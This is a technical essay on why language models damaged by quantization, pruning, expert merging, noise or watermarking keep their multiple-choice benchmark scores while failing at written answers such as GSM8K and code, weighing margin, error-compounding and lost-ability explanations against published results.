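Accuracy can also hold steady when a fair number of answers do change. An answer flip, as Dutta and colleagues define it, is an item that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, writes the effect on accuracy as

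$$\Delta\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{wrong to right}-\text{right to wrong}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

In Dutta and colleagues' main MMLU results, 8-bit SmoothQuant quantization of Llama-2-7B-chat flipped the largest share of answers, 13.62%. Accuracy fell by 2.36 points, slightly more than the 0 to 2% they give as the usual range. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-2-13B-chat had fewer flips, and the numbers going from right to wrong and from wrong to right were almost equal. The figures below are percentages of all questions, calculated from the reported accuracies and flip rates.

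| | Llama-2-7B-chat, SmoothQuant | Llama-2-13B-chat, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 47.21 | 53.54 |
| Right to wrong | 7.99 | 3.32 |
| Wrong to right | 5.63 | 3.18 |
| Wrong to a different wrong option | 7.31 | 3.52 |
| Right after quantization | 44.85 | 53.40 |

This near balance looks surprising at first, because a right answer can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option. One might therefore expect random changes to spoil far more answers than they correct.

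Top margins mostly explain why multiple-choice scores stay up. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average margin of 0.758 on the MMLU questions it answered correctly and 0.434 on those it got wrong. The smaller margin made its wrong answers easier to change, and 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.5% of them but only 3.7% of its right answers. Dutta and colleagues say wrong answers change at least twice as often as right ones, but in their table the ratio is about 1.5 to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B-chat and mostly above 2 for the larger models.

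The rest comes from which options the answers change to. If a wrong answer changed to one of the other three options at random, it would become right a third of the time. In the two cases in the table above, 44% and 47% of the wrong answers that changed became right. This makes sense if the right option had often ranked second.

The balance depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is the original accuracy, r and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that change, and s is the share of changed wrong answers that become right, then accuracy stays the same when

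$$a\,r=(1-a)\,w\,s$$

A strong model has few wrong answers that could turn right. For example, Yi-34B-chat scored 74.89% on MMLU before 4-bit GPTQ quantization. Its accuracy fell by 1.71 points afterward, even though quantization changed its wrong answers about three times as often as its right ones.

Dutta and colleagues also reproduced the effect by adding a small amount of random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge went from 53.24% to 53.49%, while 6.05% of its answers flipped. Noise contains no knowledge of science, so the newly correct answers are not evidence that the model learned anything.

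But cancellation also happens with written answers. Adding random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B flipped 8.23% of its GSM8K results but lowered accuracy only from 49.39% to 48.97%. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B-chat scored almost a point higher than the original on GSM8K, even though 18.3% of its results flipped. Cancellation therefore explains why an average score can hide changes, but not why written scores fall to zero while multiple-choice scores stay up.

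The two formats do behave differently under heavier damage. A 4-bit method from the Bitsandbytes library lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy by 4.49 points, with 17.3% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, the same method lowered accuracy by 12.85 points and flipped 27.5% of answers, with almost three newly wrong solutions for every newly right one. A disturbed calculation can end in any number, whereas multiple choice limits the model to four options, one of which is right.

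### Objections to the softmax argument

The KL formula is an approximation for small changes, and removing eight layers is a large one. If the shifts in the two-token check above were 3 logits instead of 0.6, the formula would give 4.5 nats, but the exact value would be 2.3. Almeida Felicio tested an equivalent formula by adding noise of known size to the weights of real models. The formula was accurate to within 15% below 0.25 nats, but above 2 nats the measured divergence was typically 1.4 times the prediction.

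He and colleagues report close agreement when replacing one layer at a time. They acknowledge that the approximation fails at the first and last layers. The last-layer failure matters because only that layer's output goes directly into the real logits. At every other layer, they applied W to a vector that later layers would still have changed. Their measurements show how sensitive softmax is to shifts in its input, but not how large the shift is at the output of a model with eight layers missing.

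Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether logits are stable. Adding 5 to logits of 2, 1 and 0 leaves every probability unchanged, yet the cosine similarity is only 0.85. The opposite error is more serious. Changing logits of 102, 101 and 100 to 100, 101 and 102 reverses their order and lowers the first token's probability from 67% to 9%, yet the cosine similarity is more than 0.999. Subtracting each model's average logit first would remove this problem.

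Another difference is that the similarity of the logits depends on every token in the vocabulary, however improbable, while the similarity of the probabilities depends mostly on the few most probable tokens. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore come from the choice of measure.

Softmax also never changes the order of the tokens, so under greedy decoding it cannot turn a right choice into a wrong one. Amplification by softmax could matter when a model samples its answers, but it can't have caused the coding failures of the pruned Qwen3-30B, which Lasby and colleagues tested with greedy decoding. A large KL divergence is better understood as a sign that the leading logits have moved relative to each other.

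The difference between sampling and greedy decoding also matters for quantization. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. If it shrank every margin by the same proportion, the effect would be like raising the temperature. Greedy text and multiple-choice answers based on single letters would not change, but sampled text would become more random.

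The size of the divergence also doesn't determine the damage. Almeida Felicio compared two methods of pruning weights on Gemma-3-4B, at the same average divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K text and nearly the same rate of token flips. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. The identity of the changed tokens evidently mattered more than their number.

The margin argument holds up better against these objections than the softmax argument, at least for mild damage. It implies that when a close decision changes, the model usually picks the runner-up token, which is often sensible. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this pattern in quantized agents that call software tools. Only 0.18% of their failures were new, and the original model already made the rest occasionally. Runner-up tokens could also explain why quantized chat models give readable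 but slightly worse answers, but they can hardly explain the digits and timestamp that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct produced without eight attention layers. That output suggests either very large shifts in the logits or errors that built up as the model wrote.

### The limits of the option-letter finding

He et al. explain the stability of the letters partly by their position in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities shift less. However, a token with a very small probability can't shift far in absolute terms. If a letter starts at one in a million and its logit rises by 1, its probability stays under three in a million, but that rise is enough to overtake a letter that was 0.9 logits ahead.

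Whether the letters keep their order depends on the differences between their logits. Let w_A and w_B be the rows of W that belong to the tokens A and B. Then

$$z_A-z_B=(w_A-w_B)\cdot h$$

and pruning changes this margin by (w_A − w_B)·Δh. If A was ahead, it stays ahead unless the change is negative and at least as large as the margin. He and colleagues observed that the order often survived in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but none of their three theorems implies that it should.

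The finding also concerns single letters, while many multiple-choice tests score whole answers. HellaSwag scores whole endings, so a stable set of letters in the tail can't explain why its scores hold up. Some words in those endings may be among the most probable tokens at their positions, not in the tail. The margin argument can still apply, because the ending with the highest total score stays first as long as its lead is larger than the disturbance.

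The explanation also doesn't account for the opposite pattern, as in the pruned Kimi-K2, which lost most of its MMLU score but not its ability to repair software. It fits layer removal much better than expert pruning.

### What improbable letters can measure

If the option letters rank far down the first-token distribution, the model is unlikely to begin its answer with a letter. It may instead begin with "I", as in "I believe the answer is A". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this first-token misalignment.

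The prompts He and colleagues used may have contributed to their result. Their sample multiple-choice prompts contain only a question, the words "Choose the correct answer:" and four options. They lack the solved examples and the final "Answer:" of the usual MMLU prompt, which make a model more likely to produce a letter. The letters may therefore be much more probable in a standard MMLU test than they were in this experiment.

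Scores based on very improbable options can be worthless. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in unaltered models. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right. The only allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Across 120 such prompts, the median combined probability of these five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵ in Qwen3-4B, because the model was about to answer the quoted question instead.

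The scoring program still produced a forecast because it rescaled the five tiny probabilities to sum to one. Guo and colleagues tested the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a question the reader answered correctly gets a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. The average AUC over three Qwen3 models was 0.49, and guessing gives 0.5. When they supplied the opening words "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number was the natural next token, the average rose to 0.62.

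Yet even improbable options can be informative. In another test, Guo and colleagues prompted models to judge whether their own answers were true. In the three Qwen3 models, the tokens "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ or less on MMLU questions. Comparing the probabilities of the two tokens still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

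We therefore can't judge from a low probability whether a score is meaningful. We have to compare the scores with the correct answers, as MMLU accuracy already does. Mistral without eight MLP layers scored 59.1%, far too high for randomly ordered letters, so its final hidden state must still have contained information that distinguished right options from wrong ones. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model would have given any of those options as its answer.

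Guo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens and call the total the option mass. They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning sign. Measuring the option mass before and after pruning would help test He and colleagues' explanation. If it was high in the original model and collapsed in the pruned one while accuracy stayed the same, the benchmark score would not have reflected damage that was already present at the first token of the answer.

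## Second explanation: errors build up while the model writes

When a model writes an answer, a bad token stays in the context and can cause errors at every later step. He et al. list this as one reason pruned models fail at generation. Log-likelihood scoring can't detect the problem, even with long options, because it uses teacher forcing.

### The arithmetic of a long answer

Suppose that every token has a probability ε of being a ruinous error, meaning one that spoils the whole answer. An answer of n tokens then survives with probability

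$$P(\text{no ruinous error})=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Length in tokens | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

With a per-token error rate of 1%, half of all answers have failed by token 69. If a perturbation raises the rate from 0.01% to 1%, accuracy falls by one percentage point on one-token multiple-choice answers and by 92 points on 300-token free-form answers.

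The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate in every answer. Suppose instead that half the answers have an error rate of 2% per token and the other half have none. The average rate is still 1%, but 50% of the 300-token answers contain no errors, instead of 5%. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many long answers will be error-free unless we also know how unevenly errors are spread across answers.

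The formula also assumes that the model never recovers. Suppose instead that a model that has gone off track has a probability r of recovering at each later token. The share of tokens written off track then settles at ε/(ε + r) as the text gets longer. For ε = 1% and r = 20%, that is about 5%. How much recovery helps depends on the task. A story can still be good with an odd word in it, but a wrong number in an arithmetic solution usually makes the answer wrong, even if the next sentence is fluent.

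This arithmetic only partly fits the recorded cases. With eight MLP layers removed, Mistral lost about 8% of its above-chance MMLU score. If we use 8% as a rough error rate per token, a 100-token solution would be error-free about 0.02% of the time, which is consistent with the model's score of zero on GSM8K. But a five-token answer should be error-free about 66% of the time, and the model kept only 7% of its score on NQ-Open, which asks for short factual answers.

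The version without eight attention layers fits this explanation even less well. It kept about 75% of its score on both NQ-Open and GSM8K. If NQ-Open answers take about 5 tokens and GSM8K solutions about 150, the error rate per token would be 5.6% on NQ-Open and 0.19% on GSM8K. No single rate fits both results, so length alone can't explain the losses.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a shift in the probabilities matters only if it changes which token that is. With sampling, any probability that moves to bad tokens will eventually produce one. If 1% of the probability moves to nonsensical tokens at every step and the most likely token stays the same, greedy text doesn't change, but a sampled answer of 300 tokens will contain three nonsensical tokens on average.

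Temperature and truncation change this a great deal. In an example with invented numbers, the model chooses at every step between one sensible token and 1,000 nonsensical ones, each with a logit 12 lower. A perturbation then raises the logit of every nonsensical token by 1. The table gives the chance that a 300-token answer contains no nonsensical tokens. Top-p is the threshold in nucleus sampling.

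| Decoding method | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 16% | 0.7% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Sampling, temperature 1, top-p 0.99 | 100% | 14% |
| Sampling, temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail in both models. Top-p removes the tail completely if the sensible token's probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise keeps part of it. A looser threshold, such as 99%, can therefore protect the original model completely but not the changed one. In the original model, the sensible token has 99.4% of the probability, so the decoder keeps only that token. In the changed model it has 98.4%, so the decoder also keeps 392 nonsensical tokens to reach 99%.

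The original model's 16% has a counterpart in real models. Holtzman and colleagues blame the incoherence of unrestricted sampling on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens, then used the same model to measure the perplexity of the results. Perplexity was 12.38 for human text, 22.73 for unrestricted sampling and 13.13 for nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. They think unlikely tokens create a context that makes it hard for the model to return to normal text.

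Truncation also has theoretical support. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all remaining tokens have a nonzero true probability. The guarantee holds only if the threshold is high enough to exclude the model's errors, so it fails if a perturbation lifts an impossible token above the threshold.

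Greedy decoding avoids the tail, but it can make errors last through repetition. In the same GPT-2 test, 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. A changed model that starts repeating a phrase may therefore never stop.

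### Divergence from one step to the next

He and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version with eight attention layers removed, step by step, on the question about Natalia's clips. After the first step, the similarity between the two models' hidden states, logits and probabilities dropped sharply and stayed low. The broken answer fits this pattern, since its first few words are normal.

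The measurement covers only one prompt, and it mixes two effects. Once the models have produced different words, they are continuing different sentences, so their predictions would differ even if both sentences were good. We'd expect the first change of wording to cause a sudden drop followed by a plateau, so that pattern doesn't prove that the damage keeps growing.

In a quantized model, a large divergence can be harmless. With AWQ, the KL divergence stayed nearly flat over the early steps and then rose sharply. According to He and colleagues, most of the rise came from extra text that the model produced after it had answered the question.

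They also work out how an attention layer passes errors on. The layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors v_i from earlier positions, with weights α_i that add up to one. To first order, pruning changes the output by

$$\Delta o\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta v_i+\sum_i\Delta\alpha_i\,v_i$$

The first sum comes from changes in the earlier vectors and the second from changes in how much weight each vector gets. The prompt's contribution to the error is fixed once the model has processed the prompt. The contribution from generated tokens changes at every step, because the context may now contain different tokens. The formula shows how an error can reach later steps, but not whether it grows, since errors that point in different directions can partly cancel in a weighted average.

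Lasby and colleagues have broader measurements, from 100 programming questions and versions of Qwen3-30B with half the experts merged or pruned. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69 nats:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

All the compressed models began close to the original. The two merged models then moved away from it faster than the REAP-pruned one did.

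Two further measurements agree with this. The merged models had clearly lower n-gram diversity, meaning they reused the same short token sequences more often. Their text also had higher and more variable perplexity under the original model than the pruned model's text did. On Eval+, the merged models scored 0.543 and 0.590, against 0.780 for REAP and 0.814 for the original. The models that diverged faster wrote worse programs, but even the merged models solved more than half the tasks, so most of the divergence can't have made their programs fail.

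If errors build up, scores should fall more on tasks with more steps. The same researchers tested Kimi-K2 on tool use, in which the model must call software functions correctly, either once or over a conversation of several turns.

| Test | Original | Frequency pruning, 25% of experts | REAP pruning, 50% of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, single turn | 0.840 | 0.644 | 0.785 |
| Tool calls, several turns | 0.355 | 0.045 | 0.164 |
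| Eval+ | 0.828 | 0.486 | 0.819 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.576 |

After frequency pruning, the model kept 77% of its single-turn score, 13% of its multi-turn score and none of its score on software repair, the longest task. This order would be expected if errors compound. REAP didn't fit the pattern, because it cut the multi-turn score by more than half but left software repair intact, even though a repair also takes many steps. The scores evidently depended on which abilities the pruning spared as well as on the number of steps.

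Conversation scores give similarly mixed support. The larger loss that Dutta and colleagues report on MT-Bench's second turn doesn't appear in every model. Averaged over their quantization methods, Llama-2-70B-chat lost 0.21 points on the first turn and 0.63 on the second. Llama-2-7B-chat and Yi-6B-chat also lost more on the second. But Yi-34B-chat lost 0.31 on the first turn and only 0.07 on the second, and Llama-2-13B-chat gained slightly on both. The second turn is also harder for the original models, which could account for some of the extra loss.

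### Noise added to log-probabilities

In a cleaner test, Dutta and colleagues added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B-chat without changing its weights. They argue that because this noise is positive as often as negative, it leaves perplexity unchanged however large it is, while the generated text gets worse. If so, perplexity would not reflect errors that ruin a written answer.

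The argument leaves out a step. After noise g_i has changed each log-probability, the probabilities no longer sum to one, and the model has to rescale them before it can sample. The new probability of token i is

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{g_i}}{S},\qquad S=\sum_j p_j\,e^{g_j}$$

For the correct token y, this gives log q_y = log p_y + g_y − log S. The noise g_y averages out to zero over a long text, but log S doesn't. Its average lies between 0 and σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability, and near σ²/2 when the probability is spread over many tokens. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can therefore increase the loss by as much as 0.125 nats per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 5.70 to 6.46.

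The paper's KL figures provide a way to check this. If the noise is independent of the text, the average KL divergence from the original distribution also equals the average of log S, so log perplexity should rise by exactly the average KL divergence, provided both are measured on the same text.

| Standard deviation of noise | Reported perplexity | Reported KL divergence (nats) | Perplexity implied by the KL | Text tokens that greedy decoding would pick |
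|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 5.70 | 61.3% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 37 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | about 1,650 | 21.5% |

The constant 5.70 makes sense only if the log-probabilities were not rescaled. With proper probabilities, the two larger amounts of noise would have shown up immediately in the perplexity.

A weaker version of the claim holds. When Dutta and colleagues compared Llama-2-13B with four quantized versions on Wikipedia text, the changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens were roughly symmetric around zero. Real quantization can make some correct tokens more probable and others less so, and these changes can cancel out in an average such as perplexity. Adding independent noise to every token in the vocabulary imitates this effect poorly.

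The sample replies also complicate the idea that errors compound. The prompt asked for a poem of one stanza. Under noise with a standard deviation of 3, the model wrote a few plausible lines about stars and sailors. At 5, it first continued the user's request with remarks about a haiku collection, then wrote a short poem about lily of the valley. This reply drifted from the task but was fluent, although greedy decoding at that noise level matched only 21.5% of the tokens in the test text. One reply per noise level is weak evidence, but it suggests that a changed token often does not ruin the reply.

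### Whether models recover from their own mistakes

Researchers debated accumulating errors well before anyone pruned a chat model. During training with teacher forcing, a model continues only human text, but in use it must also continue its own. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and many researchers believed that it made generated text deteriorate steadily as it grew longer.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested that belief. (This is a different He from the author of the pruning study.) The researchers used a small transformer and a small LSTM, an older type of network, both unaltered and trained on Wikipedia articles. Each model received a 20-token opening followed by either real text or text it had written itself. It then wrote 20 more tokens, and the researchers compared the quality of what it wrote in each case.

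Replacing the model's own text with real text improved the scores by only about 1%. The benefit didn't grow as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens, and tests with 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations an average of 3.61 for quality when they followed 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 when they followed the model's own text. The gap in how well the continuations fitted their context was a little larger, 3.93 against 3.80, but it didn't clearly widen with length either.

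The researchers then replaced 30% of the tokens in a context of real text with random ones, and quality fell by around 10%. Shuffling the words lowered quality by 6% after 20 tokens and 10% after 60. But when the model kept writing after a shuffled passage, its later text was better than the text immediately after the passage. He, Zhang and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

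Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated text generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert and may get into situations the expert never demonstrated. In their analysis, exposure bias makes errors accumulate, which worsens the text, but perplexity doesn't capture this accumulation because it is computed with teacher forcing.

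The two results conflict less for altered models than they seem to. He, Zhang and colleagues explain the weak effect by saying that a model's own text normally stays within its "comfort zone", close enough to what it saw in training. Their random and shuffled passages fell outside that zone and did measurable harm. A pruned model may leave it within a few words, and pruning may also have damaged whatever lets the original model recover. They also acknowledge that a model that ignored its context altogether would pass by their measure.

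The same experiment on a pruned model would directly test whether compounding errors cause the collapse. The tester would give the pruned model the first 100 tokens of the original model's correct solution and let it finish. If it broke down as quickly as it does when given only the question, its own earlier errors couldn't be the main cause.

### Watermarks as a controlled test

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer hides in generated text so that software can later recognise the text. The common KGW method uses the previous token and a secret key to select part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and adds a fixed amount δ to the logits of those tokens. This changes every next-token distribution by a known rule while the weights stay the same.

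Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, applied KGW and two relatives, EWD and SIR, to three models of about 7 billion parameters. They corrected the scores for guessing. With watermarks of moderate strength, the losses were as follows:

| Type of task | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Classification with fixed labels, such as yes or no | 10–20%, and more with SIR |
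| Multiple choice with long options | 5–10% |
| Short written answers | up to 10% on one test and 15% on another |
| Translation | 5–10%, and up to 15% with SIR |

Performance fell more on tasks with short labels than on translation, although translation should have suffered most if every changed distribution added to the risk of failure. A classification prompt always ends with the same token, such as the colon after "Answer", so KGW boosts the same labels on every question. For OPT, one of the three models, about 19% of the possible keys reduced yes-or-no accuracy to chance.

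Long options fare better because the boosts average out. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, a one-token label gets a boost of either δ or nothing, so its boost has a standard deviation of 0.5δ. The average boost over 34 tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.09δ. Ajith and colleagues found this effect in HellaSwag, where options average 34 words and the model's ranking of them was steadier when they were longer. This helps explain why scores based on whole answers can withstand a perturbation. The other tokens in a scored option dilute a disturbance at one token, whereas in generated text the disturbance can change the tokens that follow.

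The short written answers held up for another reason. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and that token was usually so far ahead that the boost didn't change the choice. Translation scores also count overlapping words, so one wrong token lowers the score only slightly. The result is evidence against compounding as a general law, but it is weaker evidence about arithmetic or code, where one token can decide whether the answer is right.

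*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) argues that likelihood-scored multiple choice makes little sense for evaluating watermarks, since a watermark acts only when the model samples. Scoring the options without the watermark will show no loss, even if the written answers have got worse. In the paper's tests of Llama models on free-form tasks, watermarking had no significant effect, and larger models lost less than smaller ones. However, the paper warns of factual errors that perplexity doesn't reveal.

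Whether multiple-choice or free-form scores fall more can depend on the watermark. *DenMark* (2026) compares several watermarks on LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. A version of KGW lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.97% to 52.63%, but its GSM8K score only from 57.62% to 53.22%. The paper's own method left MMLU almost unchanged at 63.63% but lowered GSM8K to 51.78%. These results can't be applied directly to ordinary models that write from left to right.

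### Faults in a deployed model

Next-token errors have also affected users of a commercial system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected how the system chose tokens, although the models' weights hadn't changed.

In one of these, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The other came from a compiler bug in the routine that finds the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The system normally sampled with a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999, but this truncation doesn't protect against a fault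 that raises a bad token to the top or removes the most probable one.

Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations didn't capture the degradation users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could inspect. The postmortem supports the idea that a capable model can recover from occasional bad tokens, which the simple formula rules out. But it doesn't compare multiple-choice scores with written answers, so it isn't a recorded case of the gap. A log-likelihood test would have missed the token-selection bug however often it occurred, because such a test never selects a token.

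## Third explanation: the change removes abilities that multiple choice does not test

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that pruned models often get even one-token answers wrong, including in simple arithmetic. Compounding errors should do little harm to answers this short. The researchers conclude that pruning removes skills, such as calculating and closing brackets, as well as fluency. Most multiple-choice benchmarks make little use of these skills, so a model can lose them and still score well.

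### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues deleted one whole transformer block at a time from three chat models (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct), restoring each block before deleting the next. They call each block a layer. They tested every version on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (a stricter HumanEval) and XSUM, where the task is to write short summaries of news articles.

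Removing some layers made little difference, such as early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Removing others caused steep falls on GSM8K and HumanEval+, and the positions of these layers varied with the model and the test. XSUM scores stayed largely stable, except at the few layers whose removal damaged all the model's text.

A model that can still summarise an article hasn't lost the ability to generate text, so its lower scores in mathematics and programming must have a more specific cause, though compounding errors could be part of it.

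Summarization can suffer more than math, though. When Shrestha and colleagues removed the last two layers of Llama and then retrained it briefly, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score and only 4% of its XSUM score. They also warn against adding up the single-layer results to predict the effect of removing several layers at once.

### Why repetition doesn't account for the losses

Earlier researchers attributed much of the damage from pruning to models repeating themselves in loops. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues measured how often each version repeated sequences of four tokens. They also computed Self-BLEU, a score that rises when a model's answers are more alike.

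Repetition and failure coincided in some places, such as layer 2 of Qwen. But near the layers where Qwen's and Llama's performance in mathematics and programming fell most steeply, the text remained largely intact, and the models wrote fluent but wrong solutions.

Mistral showed the opposite. Removing layer 24 sharply increased the repetition measures but didn't lower the task scores. The researchers read the answers and found that the model gave a valid response and then rambled. A scoring script that looks for the right answer isn't affected by the text after it, but a person using the model would notice the rambling at once. Repetition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low score.

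### Arithmetic in a single token

One of the fluent but wrong solutions is to a problem about a man whose 32 chickens each lay six eggs a day. The pruned model set the problem up correctly, but wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong as well.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether such slips come from writing a long answer, using 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They compared only the probabilities of the ten digits as the first token after "Answer:". Since the model writes nothing, accumulated errors can't explain a wrong digit.

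Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama lowered both accuracy and the log-probability of the correct digit. These drops occurred at roughly the same layers whose removal lowered GSM8K scores.

The researchers later compared the one-token test with written answers to the same kind of problem. This time they removed seven layers from Qwen, a quarter of the total.

| | Original | Without 7 layers |
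|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct digit | 96% | 37% |
| Writes the correct answer | 80% | 22% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10% if the answers are spread evenly. After correction for guessing, the pruned model kept 31% of the original model's score on the one-token test and 28% on the written one. Having to write the answer lowered the original model's score by 16 points and the pruned model's by 15, so nearly all the loss from pruning was present before the model wrote anything.

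This test also uses a form of log-likelihood scoring, with ten options instead of four. So log-likelihood scoring can detect the damage if the questions require the damaged skill. This is evidence against the idea that the scoring method alone keeps multiple-choice scores up.

It is less clear that the model has lost the ability. The correct digit may now rank just below another one, in which case the margin argument would explain the result. Shrestha and colleagues say their measurements describe behaviour and don't identify a mechanism inside the network.

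### How much of the GSM8K loss is arithmetic

Bad arithmetic probably causes fewer of the errors on GSM8K than faulty reasoning does. Shrestha and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort 200 wrong answers by cause: 100 from the original Qwen and 100 from the version with seven layers removed, after partial retraining. Faulty reasoning alone accounted for 67 errors in the original and 66 in the pruned model, while errors involving a miscalculation rose from 15 to 28.

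They read this as a shift towards calculation errors. But both samples contain 100 wrong answers by design, and the pruned model gets nearly seven times as many problems wrong. Scaling the samples by each model's GSM8K score gives a different picture:

| Errors per 100 problems | Original | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning only | 7 | 47 |
| Miscalculation, with or without faulty reasoning | 2 | 20 |
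| Right answer in a form the script missed, or other format failure | 2 | 4 |
| All errors | 11 | 71 |

Miscalculations rose by the largest factor, about twelve, but faulty reasoning accounted for roughly two thirds of the additional errors. Retraining had restored some arithmetic ability, so miscalculations may have made up a larger share of the additional errors straight after pruning.

The same retrained Qwen is also a poor example of multiple-choice scores staying up. It scored 40.4% on MMLU, against about 74% for the original, so it kept less than a third of the original's margin above chance. It did much better on the commonsense tests, so an average over seven benchmarks does not show how unevenly the multiple-choice scores fell.

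### Brackets and other syntax

Mistakes are easier to identify in programs, because running them produces error messages. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a sharp rise in mismatched brackets. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, the model opened an index with a square bracket and closed it with a round one, though the rest of the program looks sensible. Other versions used variables they had never defined.

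Some Mistral versions also wrote malformed markers around their code, which can stop the scoring software from finding the program. Part of Mistral's loss on coding tests may therefore come from formatting errors.

In a more controlled test, the researchers gave Qwen 200 Python expressions that each lacked one final closing bracket, which could be round, square or curly. The original model supplied the right bracket 85% of the time, and the version with seven layers removed did so 40% of the time. Picking one of the three at random would be right about a third of the time, so the pruned model had little of this skill left.

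### What merging does to a pair of experts

Lasby and colleagues make a parallel argument about mixture-of-experts models, in which the lost ability belongs to the router. For each token x, the router gives each chosen expert a weight, called a gate, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs. Take two experts with outputs f₁ and f₂ and gates g₁ and g₂. Their joint contribution is

$$g_1f_1+g_2f_2=(g_1+g_2)\,\bigl[r f_1+(1-r)f_2\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{g_1}{g_1+g_2}$$

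All these quantities depend on the token. In particular, the router can set a new value of r, the first expert's share of the mixture, for each token.

M-SMoE and HC-SMoE replace the two experts with one and add their gates together. If the merged expert behaves like a fixed blend αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂, the layer's output is off by

$$(g_1+g_2)(r-\alpha)(f_1-f_2)$$

The best fixed choice of α is about the average value of r. Squaring the error and averaging over tokens then gives

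$$\text{error}\approx E\bigl[(g_1+g_2)^2\bigr]\cdot\mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot E\bigl[\lVert f_1-f_2\rVert^2\bigr]$$

The error is zero only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts are identical. Splitting the average into three factors assumes that the factors are only weakly correlated.

Suppose the first expert outputs 10, the second outputs 0, and their gates always sum to 0.4. The router gives the first expert the larger gate for program code and the second the larger gate for stories, and both kinds of token are equally common.

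| Token | r | Original output | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a program | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| In a story | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

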